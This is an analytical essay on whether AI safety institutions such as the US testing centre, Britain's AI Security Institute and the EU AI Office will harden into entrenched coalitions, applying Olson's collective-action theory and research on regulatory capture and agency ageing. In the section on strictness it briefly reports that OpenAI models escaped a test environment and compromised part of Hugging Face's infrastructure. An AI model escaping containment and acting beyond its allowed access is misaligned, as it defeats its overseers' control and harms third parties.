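# Will AI safety institutions harden into entrenched coalitions over time?

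## The institutions in question and what entrenchment would mean for them

AI safety institutions are the public bodies, release rules and hardware controls through which governments try to limit the harm that advanced artificial intelligence can do. Most are very young. Britain and the United States announced the first government testing institutes in November 2023, the European Union opened its AI Office early in 2024, and the United States created its system for reviewing models before release in the summer of 2026. Staff, contractors and companies that have learned to comply already depend on each of these institutions for their work or market position. Scholars of older regulation have argued that such groups tend to end up defending the rules, even those that no longer work. Whether AI safety institutions will follow this pattern depends first on what they can do and on what counts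 as entrenchment.

Much of this activity concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the frontier as a moving benchmark. It places OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several Chinese companies also building such models. Because the benchmark moves, a rule about frontier models needs updating more often than a rule about lead in petrol.

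### Testing bodies

The American testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no power to compel anyone. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements in 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's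 public funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The centre has no statute of its own, though the House science committee approved a bill to give it one in June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

Private companies do part of the centre's work. Scale AI, which sells testing infrastructure to governments and businesses, worked with the centre under a joint research agreement to build DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the company "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields.

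Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models before release. It too depends on the developers' consent, because it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In autumn 2026 it lost early access for 17 days after the White House asked American developers to hold new models back. The British public pays for the institute, and HM Treasury promised it a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

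The EU AI Office is a different sort of body because it is part of the European Commission, which enforces law. The Commission is the sole enforcer of the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by LawAI, a legal research institute. Developers of models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk" must track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. The office is also publicly funded. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) put its setup funding at €46.5 million in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*.

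### Approval systems and compute controls

An approval system keeps a product or firm out of a market, by law or in practice, until an authority lets it in. The American system for frontier models does this only in practice, not by law. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

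The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress still calls the result de facto licensing, because ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to pull two Anthropic models from public access, and OpenAI then held back the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the framework was still secret, so Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered. The order creates no fee. Agencies pay from their ordinary appropriations, and developers bear the cost of any delay.

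Some controls on computing power, or "compute", set a threshold on the amount of calculation used to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for decimals. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained on more than 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need over three thousand years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running constantly at full speed would need about 116 days. Developers of models above the threshold must report certain safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the largest must also send it quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Developers pay for their own compliance, and the state pays for the office.

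Compute is attractive as a trigger, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, because a developer can know the figure before training starts and because it is tied to expensive hardware. But it is a screen rather than a measure of danger, and it becomes less effective as algorithms become more efficient.

The other kind of control applies to the chips themselves. American export rules require companies to get a Commerce Department licence before they ship the most advanced AI chips to certain countries. Public money pays for the licensing staff, while chip makers and their customers bear the delayed or lost sales. The Biden administration issued a worldwide scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* could only list the forms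 that replacement might take.

### A test that nobody wants to lose

An institution is entrenched when groups that benefit from its rules can block changes that new evidence calls for.

Suppose a country requires every frontier model to pass a 500-question test on chemical weapons before release. In the first year four models out of twenty fail, and their developers fix them. By the fifth year all forty models submitted pass. Developers have trained on similar questions, and the models have "overfit", meaning they have learned the test without becoming any safer. (Fenkell told FedScoop that this risk is why DualChem's questions are kept out of circulation.) Meanwhile a university group has shown that a novice can get dangerous help from any of the forty by splitting one request into ten innocent-looking ones, so the test no longer detects dangerous models.

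Six accredited laboratories run the test, at $400,000 a model. Suppose staff, computing and a normal profit come to $100,000. The remaining $300,000 is rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay, and here it depends on a rule. Over forty models that makes $12 million a year, or $2 million for each laboratory. For the licensed developers, the fee is tiny compared with the cost of training, and they employ people who know exactly how to pass. They might fail a replacement test, and in the meantime the old one slows down newcomers. An official who scraps the test will be blamed if a chemical attack follows, whereas one who keeps it can cite the forty certificates in defense.

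None of these people has to lie, or to conspire with the others. Most of them may sincerely think the test does some good.

So far, the example shows only that some groups have motives to keep the existing test. Now the university group proposes a better one. The laboratories warn of disruption, the developers ask for a long consultation, and the agency agrees to study the matter. If this response is enough to stop the new test, the old one is entrenched. If the agency hears the same objections and switches within a year, the old test was not entrenched, even though all the same groups had an interest in keeping it. Showing that a group profits from a rule therefore proves little without evidence that the group can block improvements to it, which is harder to establish.

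No country yet tests frontier models quite like this. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. The example is also easier than real cases are likely to be, because it assumes the test is useless. Experts will usually disagree about whether a test is useless, and a group with money at stake can still be right. The definition works best on rules whose drafters recorded the facts they relied on, because others can then check whether those facts still hold.

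### Capture, durability and strictness

Entrenchment is different from regulatory capture, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In capture, a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A captured agency can still change its rules quickly, even within days of a phone call. Entrenchment concerns whether the rules can change, and the people blocking change may come from outside the industry altogether, like the laboratories and officials in the example. Araujo and colleagues recorded a worry among critics that the first institutes' closeness to developers might affect their impartiality. That worry is about capture, and it would be just as serious if the institutes revised their tests every month.

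A rule's age does not by itself prove that it is entrenched. Age matters only once the facts behind the rule have changed. The US road safety agency, for example, crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, and a test like that can reasonably last for decades because human bodies break in much the same way as they always did.

Strictness, the easiest of these to confuse with entrenchment, is a separate property, since a lax rule can be entrenched too. California may soon provide an example. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under SB 53 a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an incident of that kind will often fall outside the duty. LawAI recommends widening the definition, and a state executive order has already asked officials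 to propose amendments. If developers who prefer the narrow duty manage to block the amendments, the entrenched rule would be a weak one. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory access to models, and of a power to stop them, among the gaps in the country's regime. Filling those gaps would make the regime much stricter but would not determine how easily Parliament could revise it later.

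### Four signs to look for

Nobody can observe "the ability to block" directly, so the evidence has to come from indirect signs, of which four are worth tracking. The first and last bear directly on the definition. The other two are weak evidence on their own because they have several innocent explanations.

1. Rules stay the same after their factual basis has changed. What to measure is the gap between the date when the change became public knowledge and the date when the rule caught up. SB 53's threshold is a natural candidate, because LawAI expects models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP to overtake today's frontier in the near future. Two cautions apply. Regulators can alter a rule in practice and leave its text alone, as the European Commission did when it issued guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents, so guidance matters as much as statute. And a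 rule may go stale simply because nobody has time to fix it, which is a real possibility at an American centre with $10 million a year and, as ABC News reported in November 2026, no permanent leader.

2. Fewer new firms enter. This means counting the developers that release their first frontier model each year, and the testing companies that win their first accreditation where accreditation exists. The cost of training could push the first number down with no help from regulation, so a comparison group is useful. The American framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). If entry dried up among closed developers and held steady among open ones, the rules would come under more suspicion, although the two groups differ in other ways, nationality among them.

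3. Staff move between the regulator and the regulated. An official who expects to sell her knowledge of a rule has some reason not to make that knowledge worthless. But a technical agency has few other places to recruit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count it as a success that the British institute has drawn top technical people into government for less than private-sector pay. What would be telling is a pattern of officials leaving for jobs that exist only because of the rules they ran. Transfers within government fall outside this sign, including the planned move of three senior CAISSI officials that Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described.

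4. Reform proposals fail because the people who live off the rules oppose them. This is the most direct evidence and the hardest to collect, since much lobbying leaves no public record. A convincing case needs a proposal with evidence behind it, its defeat, and a record of who fought it and what they stood to lose. The Federation of American Scientists has put forward one proposal to watch: a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators, which would threaten the business of vendors whom developers now pick for themselves. Those vendors might also have sound objections, on cost or on speed. Their opposition would point to entrenchment only if the proposal failed after somebody without a stake had examined the objections and found them weak.

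## How interest groups accumulate: Olson's theory and its tests

The economist Mancur Olson made the best-known argument that groups with a stake in existing rules multiply as a society ages, and he developed it in two books. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why some groups organise and others never do. *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) explains what happens to a country's economy as organised groups accumulate. Both books are about whole nations, so applying them to a single regulator takes some care.

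### Why some groups organise and others do not

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) asked whether people who share an interest each have good reason to help pay for pursuing it. Economists had mostly assumed that they do. Olson (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *Collective Action*, explained that a farmer who would gain from a tariff on his crop still has little reason to pay dues to the lobby fighting for it. He gets the higher price whether he pays or not, and his dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. Taking the benefit without paying is called free riding.

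The condition for acting alone is simple. Let G be what a lobbying campaign would win for the whole group, C what it costs, and s one member's share of the gain. That member will pay for the campaign single-handed only if

s × G > C

Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and wins $20 million. In a group of ten equal members, each gets $2 million, so any one of them would pay the whole bill. In a group of a hundred, each gets $200,000, so no one would pay the whole bill, even though the group would come out $19 million ahead. In a group of a million, each gets $20.

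Even a member who does act will spend too little for the group. If he receives a tenth of the group's gain, he stops when his last dollar brings him a dollar back, though another dollar would still bring the group ten. Small groups can close this gap by bargaining, because each member notices whether the others are paying and can make his own contribution depend on theirs. In a very large group, one member's refusal doesn't change anyone else's behaviour, so members have no basis for bargaining. Where members differ in size, the largest may pay for everyone while the rest benefit without paying, a result Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small".

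Large groups therefore need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. A union can make membership a condition of the job. American farm organisations got most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates farmers received from associated co-operatives and insurance companies. Medical associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly lack such incentives, and so do firms and workers not yet in a trade. So in a dispute over a rule, the organised side will usually consist of people already subject to it.

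The same reasoning applies to voters. A citizen who spends her evenings studying trade policy puts in all the effort herself but receives perhaps a millionth of the benefit of a better policy, so most citizens sensibly don't study it. Olson calls this "rational ignorance" in *How Bright are the Northern Lights?*, a short book on the Swedish economy that he finished in 1990.

### Why groups pile up

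Most groups that could organise take years to do so, because they need able leaders and some luck. Olson's example is Jimmy Hoffa, later a powerful American union leader, who worked in a Michigan warehouse as a young man. Hoffa and his friends chose to strike and form a union on a hot June day, when a large shipment of strawberries and other fresh produce had just arrived. The managers gave in before the fruit could rot.

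Once a group exists, it has little reason to disband. A doctor will keep paying her association for the insurance and the journal whether or not its lobbying still achieves anything. Olson describes groups ending through totalitarian repression, revolution, or unconditional defeat in war. If new groups keep forming and old ones seldom disband, their number will grow for as long as peace lasts.

### What a narrow coalition can gain

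This matters mainly because most organised groups, Olson argued, will not use their influence to make the country richer. He illustrated this with a group whose members earn 1% of national income.

Put that group in a country with a national income of $1 trillion, so that its members earn $10 billion. Suppose they win a rule that moves $1 billion a year to them and, by keeping out competitors and misdirecting investment, shrinks national income by $40 billion. They bear 1% of the shrinkage, or $400 million, and finish $600 million ahead. The rule goes on paying them until the damage reaches $100 billion. In general, a coalition with a share s of national income gains from a transfer T that causes a loss L whenever

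T > s × L, or L/T < 1/s

A coalition with 1% of society's income can profit from a transfer that costs society up to 100 times what the coalition receives. If it lobbies instead for a policy that makes everyone richer, it bears the full cost of lobbying but gets only 1% of the benefit, so the effort is worthwhile only if society gains more than 100 times that cost. This is why Olson called such groups distributional coalitions, organised groups that seek a larger share of society's income for their members rather than a larger total.

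The figure of 100 is a ceiling, and real coalitions should fall well short of it. The economist Gary Becker argued that people resist a transfer harder as it costs them more, which should eliminate the most wasteful transfers. Olson thought this was partly true but that rational ignorance weakens the resistance. Coalitions rarely ask for cash, because voters would see who was getting it. Instead they ask for limits on entry, price supports or tariffs, and give a public reason. In Olson's example, physicians seek to keep out "unqualified" newcomers, citing the good of patients. Safety rules suit this purpose unusually well, because the public reason is often genuine and few voters can check whether a particular rule still serves it.

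A group that covers much of the economy faces different incentives. If a union federation's members earn a third of national income, 1/s falls to 3, and they lose from any transfer that costs society more than three times what they receive. Olson called such organisations "encompassing". He thought Sweden's big union federation and employers' federation helped explain why the country had stayed rich despite very high taxes.

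### From groups to sclerosis

Olson draws nine implications from this reasoning in *The Rise and Decline of Nations*. Heckelman's 2007 review of the tests, *Explaining the rain*, singles out the three that Olson gave the most attention. Implication 2 is that stable societies with unchanged borders accumulate more organisations and cartels over time. Implication 4 is that such groups, on balance, lower efficiency and total income and make politics more divisive. Implication 7 is that distributional coalitions reduce growth by slowing the adoption of new technologies and the movement of resources when conditions change. Olson calls the whole process, in which growth and adaptation slow as coalitions accumulate, institutional sclerosis.

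Part of the slowness comes from how coalitions work internally. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) quotes another of Olson's implications, that coalitions have crowded agendas and decide more slowly than the firms and people in them. Regulation adds to the delay because a firm may need a fresh approval to use a new method, and Olson pointed out that rivals who would lose from the innovation can use the approval process to hold it up.

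The prediction that AI safety institutions will harden as they age depends on Implication 2, that interest groups accumulate over time. Implication 7 describes the damage and comes closest to what entrenchment means, but a coalition could in principle do that damage in a regulator's first year. Only accumulation gives a reason to expect an institution to be worse after thirty years than after three. Implication 4 matters less here, because keeping a rule that the evidence no longer supports may not visibly affect national income.

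### What the tests found

Olson's own statistical evidence came from the American states. He counted a state's age from its admission to the Union, except for the former Confederate states, which he counted from the end of the Civil War because he thought Reconstruction had rebuilt their institutions. Older states had more union members and slower income growth, and income also grew more slowly in states with more union members. These correlations fit the theory, but union membership is a narrow measure of interest groups, and the older states are also the ones that industrialised early and that people later left for the South and West.

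Oates and Wallis's 1988 paper, *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, replaced Olson's data from the 1960s with a panel of states covering the twentieth century. It found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly once other factors are held equal. Younger states also had relatively large governments, although Olson's theory might lead one to expect small ones. The only version of the analysis that supported Olson assumed that coalitions caused all migration between states. A family may leave Ohio for Arizona because old interest groups have slowed Ohio's economy or because it wants sunshine, and state growth figures cannot separate the two. Oates and Wallis considered this a formidable obstacle to any test of the theory, so their study is more a failure to confirm Olson than a refutation.

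Gray and Lowery (1988), in *Interest Group Politics and Economic Growth in the U.S. States*, objected to the design of tests of Olson's theory. Olson argued that stability produces interest groups, groups change policy, and policy slows growth. Correlating stability with growth at one point in time cannot show whether each of these steps occurs. Gray and Lowery built a fuller model with new measures of group influence, ran it on state data from the late 1970s and early 1980s, and found effects quite unlike the ones Olson had predicted. In *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth?* (Brace, Cohen and colleagues, 1989), Brace and Cohen argued that this model overstated the role of interest group size and left out crucial outside influences on growth, while Gray and Lowery defended it.

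Comparisons between countries also give mixed results. Olson thought that Germany and Japan grew so fast after 1945 because defeat had destroyed their old coalitions, while Britain, which had not been conquered, kept its own and stagnated. Woodruff (2001), in *Power and Prosperity*, a hostile review of Olson's last book, calls this "flatly absurd" to anyone who knows the history of interest groups in the two defeated countries, but does not argue the point. Sweden also fits the theory poorly. Gustafsson (1986), in *Rise and Decline of Nations*, observed that it grew strongly between 1870 and 1970 while a number of distributional coalitions were strongly organised. He also found little support for Olson's claim that broad organisations behave better. Some evidence from Germany does support Olson. Zimmermann and Horgos (2008), in *Interest Groups and Economic Performance*, followed the number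 of groups on the German lobby list from 1973 to 2006 and found that more group activity went with lower growth and higher inflation. This is weak evidence, though, because it covers a single country over three decades in which much else happened to its economy.

Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works, both regressions and national case studies, and concluded that they generally but not universally support institutional sclerosis. The method, type of journal and author's continent did not explain which studies supported Olson. The record is respectable for so broad a theory, but many of the studies followed Olson's own framework and probably inherited its problems, including migration. Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, later ran a meta-regression, a statistical analysis of earlier studies' results that tests whether differences in design explain their disagreements. She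 suggested that the theory is too broad for econometrics to settle and that a proper test would also have to look at institutions.

The more serious gap for AI institutions is that only a handful of these studies directly tested whether groups accumulate during periods of stability, which is the link the ageing prediction rests on. Most related stability to growth and assumed that groups had accumulated in between. Bischoff (2003) did count the groups, in *Determinants of the Increase in the Number of Interest Groups*, and pointed out that they might multiply simply because economies develop. Using data from 21 OECD countries, Bischoff found no significant effect of the length of political stability on the number of groups, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect.

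The number of groups may also be the wrong measure of their influence, because twenty lobbies that cancel one another out may block less than one unopposed lobby. Unger and Van Waarden (1999) argued in *Interest Associations and Economic Growth* that having more associations does not give them more political influence, and that associations can help an economy grow.

### Do groups crowd each other out?

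Gray and Lowery then challenged the accumulation claim itself, using ideas from population biology. They proposed that a state's economy supports only so many lobbying organisations, just as a pond supports only so many fish, and called this limit the economy's carrying capacity.

Lowery and Gray (1997), in *How some rules just don't matter*, set out the model and tested it on the organisations registered to lobby state legislatures in 1990. States with larger economies had more of these organisations, but the increase tapered off as economic size rose. States with closer party competition also had more, presumably because some interests stand to lose from a change of government and others to gain. Economic size and party competition together accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between 49 states, in a model that did not include the age of the state.

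Two processes could produce the tapering. Fewer new groups might form in a crowded field, because a manufacturer who already belongs to a chamber of commerce, a manufacturers' association and a producers' group gains little from joining a fourth body. Or groups might keep forming while more of the existing ones die, as specialised newcomers displace them. Gray and Lowery's early work supported the second explanation. For example, if 60 groups form in a state every year and 5% of its 400 existing groups die, 20 disappear and the total grows by 40. If crowding has raised the death rate to 10% by the time there are 600 groups, 60 disappear and the total stops growing. Olson's theory needs the death rate to stay low for groups to keep accumulating, but in this model the rate rises with crowding.

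The evidence that crowding happens is stronger than the evidence for how it works. Gray and Lowery returned to the question in *The expression of density dependence in state communities of organized interests* (2001), with more complete data and a fuller model, and got "sharply different results" about entries and exits. The ceiling was inferred by comparing small and large states in a single year, because nobody had yet seen the numbers level off. The average state had 196 registered organisations in 1975 and 587 in 1990.

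That growth is also hard to explain with Olson's theory. Most states were already more than a century old in 1975, so another fifteen years of stability should not have produced threefold growth. Lowery and Gray left Florida out of their main results because its registrations had risen sharply to twice those of any other state, and they thought the most likely cause was the uproar over a short-lived sales tax on services. If they are right, a large population of lobbyists can appear within a few years when a government does something that many people care about, largely regardless of the government's age.

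A ceiling on the number of groups would undermine the idea that entrenchment steadily worsens with time alone. It would not rule out entrenchment, because the groups that survive in a crowded field may be the strongest, and a stable total of 600 can still include the one group that matters for a given rule.

### From a national economy to one regulator

Olson's account of who organises carries over well to a single regulator, where the incentives are, if anything, stronger. The six laboratories in the chemical-weapons example share $12 million a year of rent, or $2 million each. If a campaign to keep the test costs $1 million, each laboratory would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign alone. Spread over a country of 300 million people, the same $12 million comes to four cents each. The public loses more from the danger that the test misses, but no one is charged for that loss directly.

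The redistribution arithmetic gets more extreme too. The laboratories take in $16 million a year between them. In a trillion-dollar economy, their share of it, s, is about 0.0016%, and 1/s is more than 60,000. A coalition this small bears almost none of the economic damage its rule causes. A large AI developer differs because a bad rule may delay its own products, so it could end up supporting or opposing the rule.

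Olson's timetable applies poorly to a single regulator. He expected accumulation to take decades because organising thousands of farmers or dockers is hard, but a regulator with a handful of large beneficiaries may face an effective coalition almost at once. About half of the registered lobbyists in Lowery and Gray's 1990 data were institutions acting for themselves, which had no members to recruit and so no free-rider problem to solve. Woodruff makes a related point about the Soviet Union, where ministries were already blocking planners under Stalin, too early for a slow build-up to explain it. For one regulator, the number of beneficiaries and the size of each one's stake are probably better warning signs than the institution's age.

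The growth studies also don't transfer to AI safety institutions, whether they support Olson's theory or not. A single outdated safety test would not show up in national income, and these studies did not measure how long outdated rules survive. An entrenched agency is also easier to remove than the coalitions Olson described. He looked to war and revolution to clear away a nation's coalitions, whereas a legislature can overhaul or abolish one agency by an ordinary vote. The Trump administration dropped its predecessor's worldwide chip rule without a legislative vote. A legislature may not act, however, when so few voters are watching.

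Olson also has much less to say about officials whose own careers and reputations depend on a rule than about coalitions that press on government from outside. These officials are among the people with the most at stake, and inside a single agency they write the drafts, choose the evidence and decide how long a review will take.

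## How regulatory agencies change as they age

Well before Olson wrote about nations, political scientists argued that regulators decay with age. Their argument covers both an agency's officials and the companies it regulates. Much of the evidence came from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to stop railroads from overcharging farmers and favouring some shippers over others.

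### Bernstein's life cycle and the railroad commission

Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) gives the best-known account of how agencies age, dividing a commission's life into four stages. During gestation, a grievance builds for perhaps twenty years until the legislature passes a law. In its youth, the commission is zealous but inexperienced. Companies fight its orders in court, and the public stops paying attention because it thinks the problem is solved. In maturity, the commission relies on precedent, avoids conflict, and comes to see its job as managing the industry more than policing it. In old age, it mostly protects existing arrangements, and its staff and budget shrink until a scandal or emergency forces reform.

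The ICC's history supports a slightly different account. In *The Marasmus of the ICC* ("marasmus" is a medical term for wasting away), Huntington (1952) argued that an agency has to keep more political support than opposition, so it must change its supporters as their strength changes. Until the First World War, the ICC relied on farmers, shippers and sympathetic presidents, while the railroads and the courts opposed it. By the war's end, it had stopped the worst abuses, the railroads had accepted it, and the shippers were losing interest. The ICC turned to the railroads for support, and their backing helped it gain authority over other carriers and resist presidential control. The railroads then lost influence as trucks and aircraft took much of their traffic, but the ICC kept relying on them and began to decline.

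Huntington's figures show an agency in trouble. The Supreme Court upheld the ICC in about 93% of cases from 1936 to 1940, 82% in the next five years and 74% in the five after that. The ICC's staff fell from about 2,280 to 2,160 between 1947 and 1950. But the Court's declining support may partly reflect its new membership, since President Roosevelt had replaced most of the justices by the mid-1940s. The ICC's age also explains less than it seems to. The agency switched supporters successfully when it was past thirty, and its later failure had much to do with the arrival of trucks. On Huntington's reasoning, an AI testing body that depended on the goodwill of today's leading developers would be in danger whenever a different kind of developer overtook them, regardless of the body's age.

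### Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation

The economist George Stigler doubted that regulators start out independent of the industries they regulate. He argued in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" that politicians supply regulation to industries in return for votes and money. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, explain that companies usually prefer limits on entry over subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with newcomers. If Stigler was right, ageing has little to do with whether a regulator serves its industry, because it can do so from the day it opens.

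Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that American states with shorter railroad hauls set tighter weight limits on trucks in the 1930s, and inferred that railroads had used the limits against trucking, which threatened them most on short routes. Carrigan and Coglianese cite an alternative explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Sparsely populated states have longer hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a state that cared only about safety might set the same limits. Stigler also studied when states began licensing occupations such as dentistry and embalming, but called those results "not robust".

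From the late 1970s the United States dismantled many of the controls on prices and entry that had protected airlines, trucking companies and other industries. Some scholars think the controls had become less valuable to those industries, and others credit the economists who criticised them. Mahoney (2025), in *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, points to changes in Congress. Until 1970 committee chairs owed their posts to seniority and held enormous power, so an industry could trade favours with the same few people for decades. Reforms in the early 1970s, which had quite different aims, weakened the chairs and multiplied the subcommittees. Such long bargains became hard to keep up, and on his account this helped to end the protective rules that depended on them.

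### Martimort's model of an ageing agency

*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) presents a mathematical model in which capture grows out of repeated dealings between a regulator and an interest group, in this case the regulated firm. The model also includes a political principal, the legislature or minister for whom the regulator works.

The regulator sometimes learns something the principal cannot see, for example that the firm's costs are lower than it admits. The firm would like him to keep quiet and would do something for him in return. No court will enforce that bargain, so he has to trust the firm to keep its word.

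A regulator and a firm can come to trust each other if they deal repeatedly. Suppose the regulator's silence is worth $5 million a year to the firm, which has promised him favours worth $1 million each year in return. If the firm cheats, it saves $1 million now but loses $4 million in every later year, because he will never stay silent again. A firm that values next year's dollar at 90 cents today values that loss at $36 million, so it keeps its promise. If the same opportunity came only once in twenty years, the loss would be worth about $550,000, less than the firm would save by cheating. The firm would therefore cheat, and a regulator who foresaw this would report honestly.

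The principal can foresee the bargain too. It could pay the regulator for reporting bad news, which would cost public money. Or it could reduce the regulator's discretion by fixing in advance more of what the firm must do. Less would then depend on his report, so his silence would be worth less, but the rules would make poorer use of what he knows.

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain that in Martimort's model this departure from efficient regulation grows over time. The bargain between the regulator and the firm depends on both expecting future gains. A restriction that takes effect in year ten makes silence less valuable that year and also weakens the bargain in the nine years before, while a restriction that applies only in year one helps only in that year. A principal planning the whole sequence therefore puts the tightest limits late, and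 the agency becomes more rule-bound as it ages.

This result holds only if the players are patient and expect to keep dealing with one another, and the regulator knows things the principal doesn't. The principal must also be able to commit to future restrictions but unable to commit to future rewards for the regulator. Real legislatures can't fully bind their successors, though they can make an agency independent of those successors. Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2003) found that independence makes capture harder to deter and policy harder for later governments to change.

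The model matters here because it explains rigidity as a precaution the principal chose, without anyone defending a profitable rule against reform. An agency that keeps applying an outdated rule may therefore be constrained by an old defence against capture, and giving its officials more discretion could bring back the risk of capture.

### Why a job binds better than a bribe

In Martimort's model the regulator stays for a long time. De Chiara and Schwarz show how an unwritten bargain can survive even when officials leave after a few years, as many do, though short tenures should make it harder to sustain.

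In the model, a firm seeks approval for a new product in each period, and a different expert examines each one. In the illustrative example, approval earns the firm 20, half of the products are unsafe, and an unsafe product does 30 of damage. The expert always finds the danger, but one time in five he can hide the evidence at a personal cost of 0.5. The government approves the product unless he reports a danger.

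Promising the expert a bribe after approval will not persuade him to hide the evidence. The next expert cannot see whether the firm paid, so the firm gains nothing by keeping its promise, and the current expert knows this. A promised job can persuade him because everyone can see whether he gets it. When a lenient expert moves to a well-paid post at the firm, his successors learn that leniency is rewarded, and a firm that broke its promise would lose their cooperation. If the firm values the next period's earnings at 90% of today's, it can credibly promise a salary premium of up to about 2.8, far more than the 0.5 cost of hiding the evidence. It would be unable to promise enough only if it valued those earnings at less than about 23% of today's.

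The parties never need to discuss any of this, so protecting whistleblowers may reveal nothing. The firm can also say that it hired the expert for his skill, which may well be true.

A blanket ban on industry jobs would stop this kind of capture, but it would also prevent firms from using what former officials know. De Chiara and Schwarz find that a conditional ban is usually more efficient. Under this ban, an expert may join the industry only if his report went against the firm, so a job can no longer reward leniency. If a former expert is worth 2 to the firm and half of all products are unsafe, the conditional ban preserves an average value of 1 per period that a blanket ban would lose.

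The conditional ban works only where people can tell a favourable report from an unfavourable one. The paper concedes that a blanket ban may be the only effective tool for prosecutors, whose toughness is hard to judge. A conditional ban might also lead a firm to spend less on safety, because the more bad reports it received, the more experts it could hire. It would miss an official who reported honestly on every model but defended an outdated test to keep her knowledge of it valuable.

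Evidence is mixed on whether officials who later take private jobs are more lenient while in office. In research that De Chiara and Schwarz review, Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms they later joined, and that other inventors cited those patents less. But DeHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms had, if anything, enforced the law more aggressively, although those who went on to work in Washington tended to be laxer. Officials can impress future employers by being tough as well as by being lenient. Mahoney thinks later private jobs became a more important form of payment after the 1970s, as long-term bargains with committee chairs broke down.

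### Do agencies ever die?

The belief that government agencies live for ever owes much to Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman identified 175 organisations that existed within the American federal government in 1923 and found that 148 of them were still there in 1973. About 15% had disappeared in fifty years, or roughly one in 300 each year.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He reported that 62% of agencies created after 1946 had gone by 1997. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, Wilson Quarterly's summary of the study, gives a slightly lower figure of 59% (251 of 426). Either figure would imply that about one in 25 agencies died each year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate, if the government had created them at an even pace and their risk of termination had stayed constant.

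The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kaufman compared lists from two dates, so an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1945 appears on neither. His sample also included only organisations that had survived until 1923, whereas Lewis followed new ones from the start. Both could be right if young agencies often close and those that survive rarely do. However, the studies covered different periods, and the pattern may have changed.

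A new agency may defy its founders or do its job badly, but closing it is costly and irreversible. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) suggest in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians might therefore wait to see how it performs. An agency that has made few visible mistakes after many years would then be fairly safe, even if no interest group protected it.

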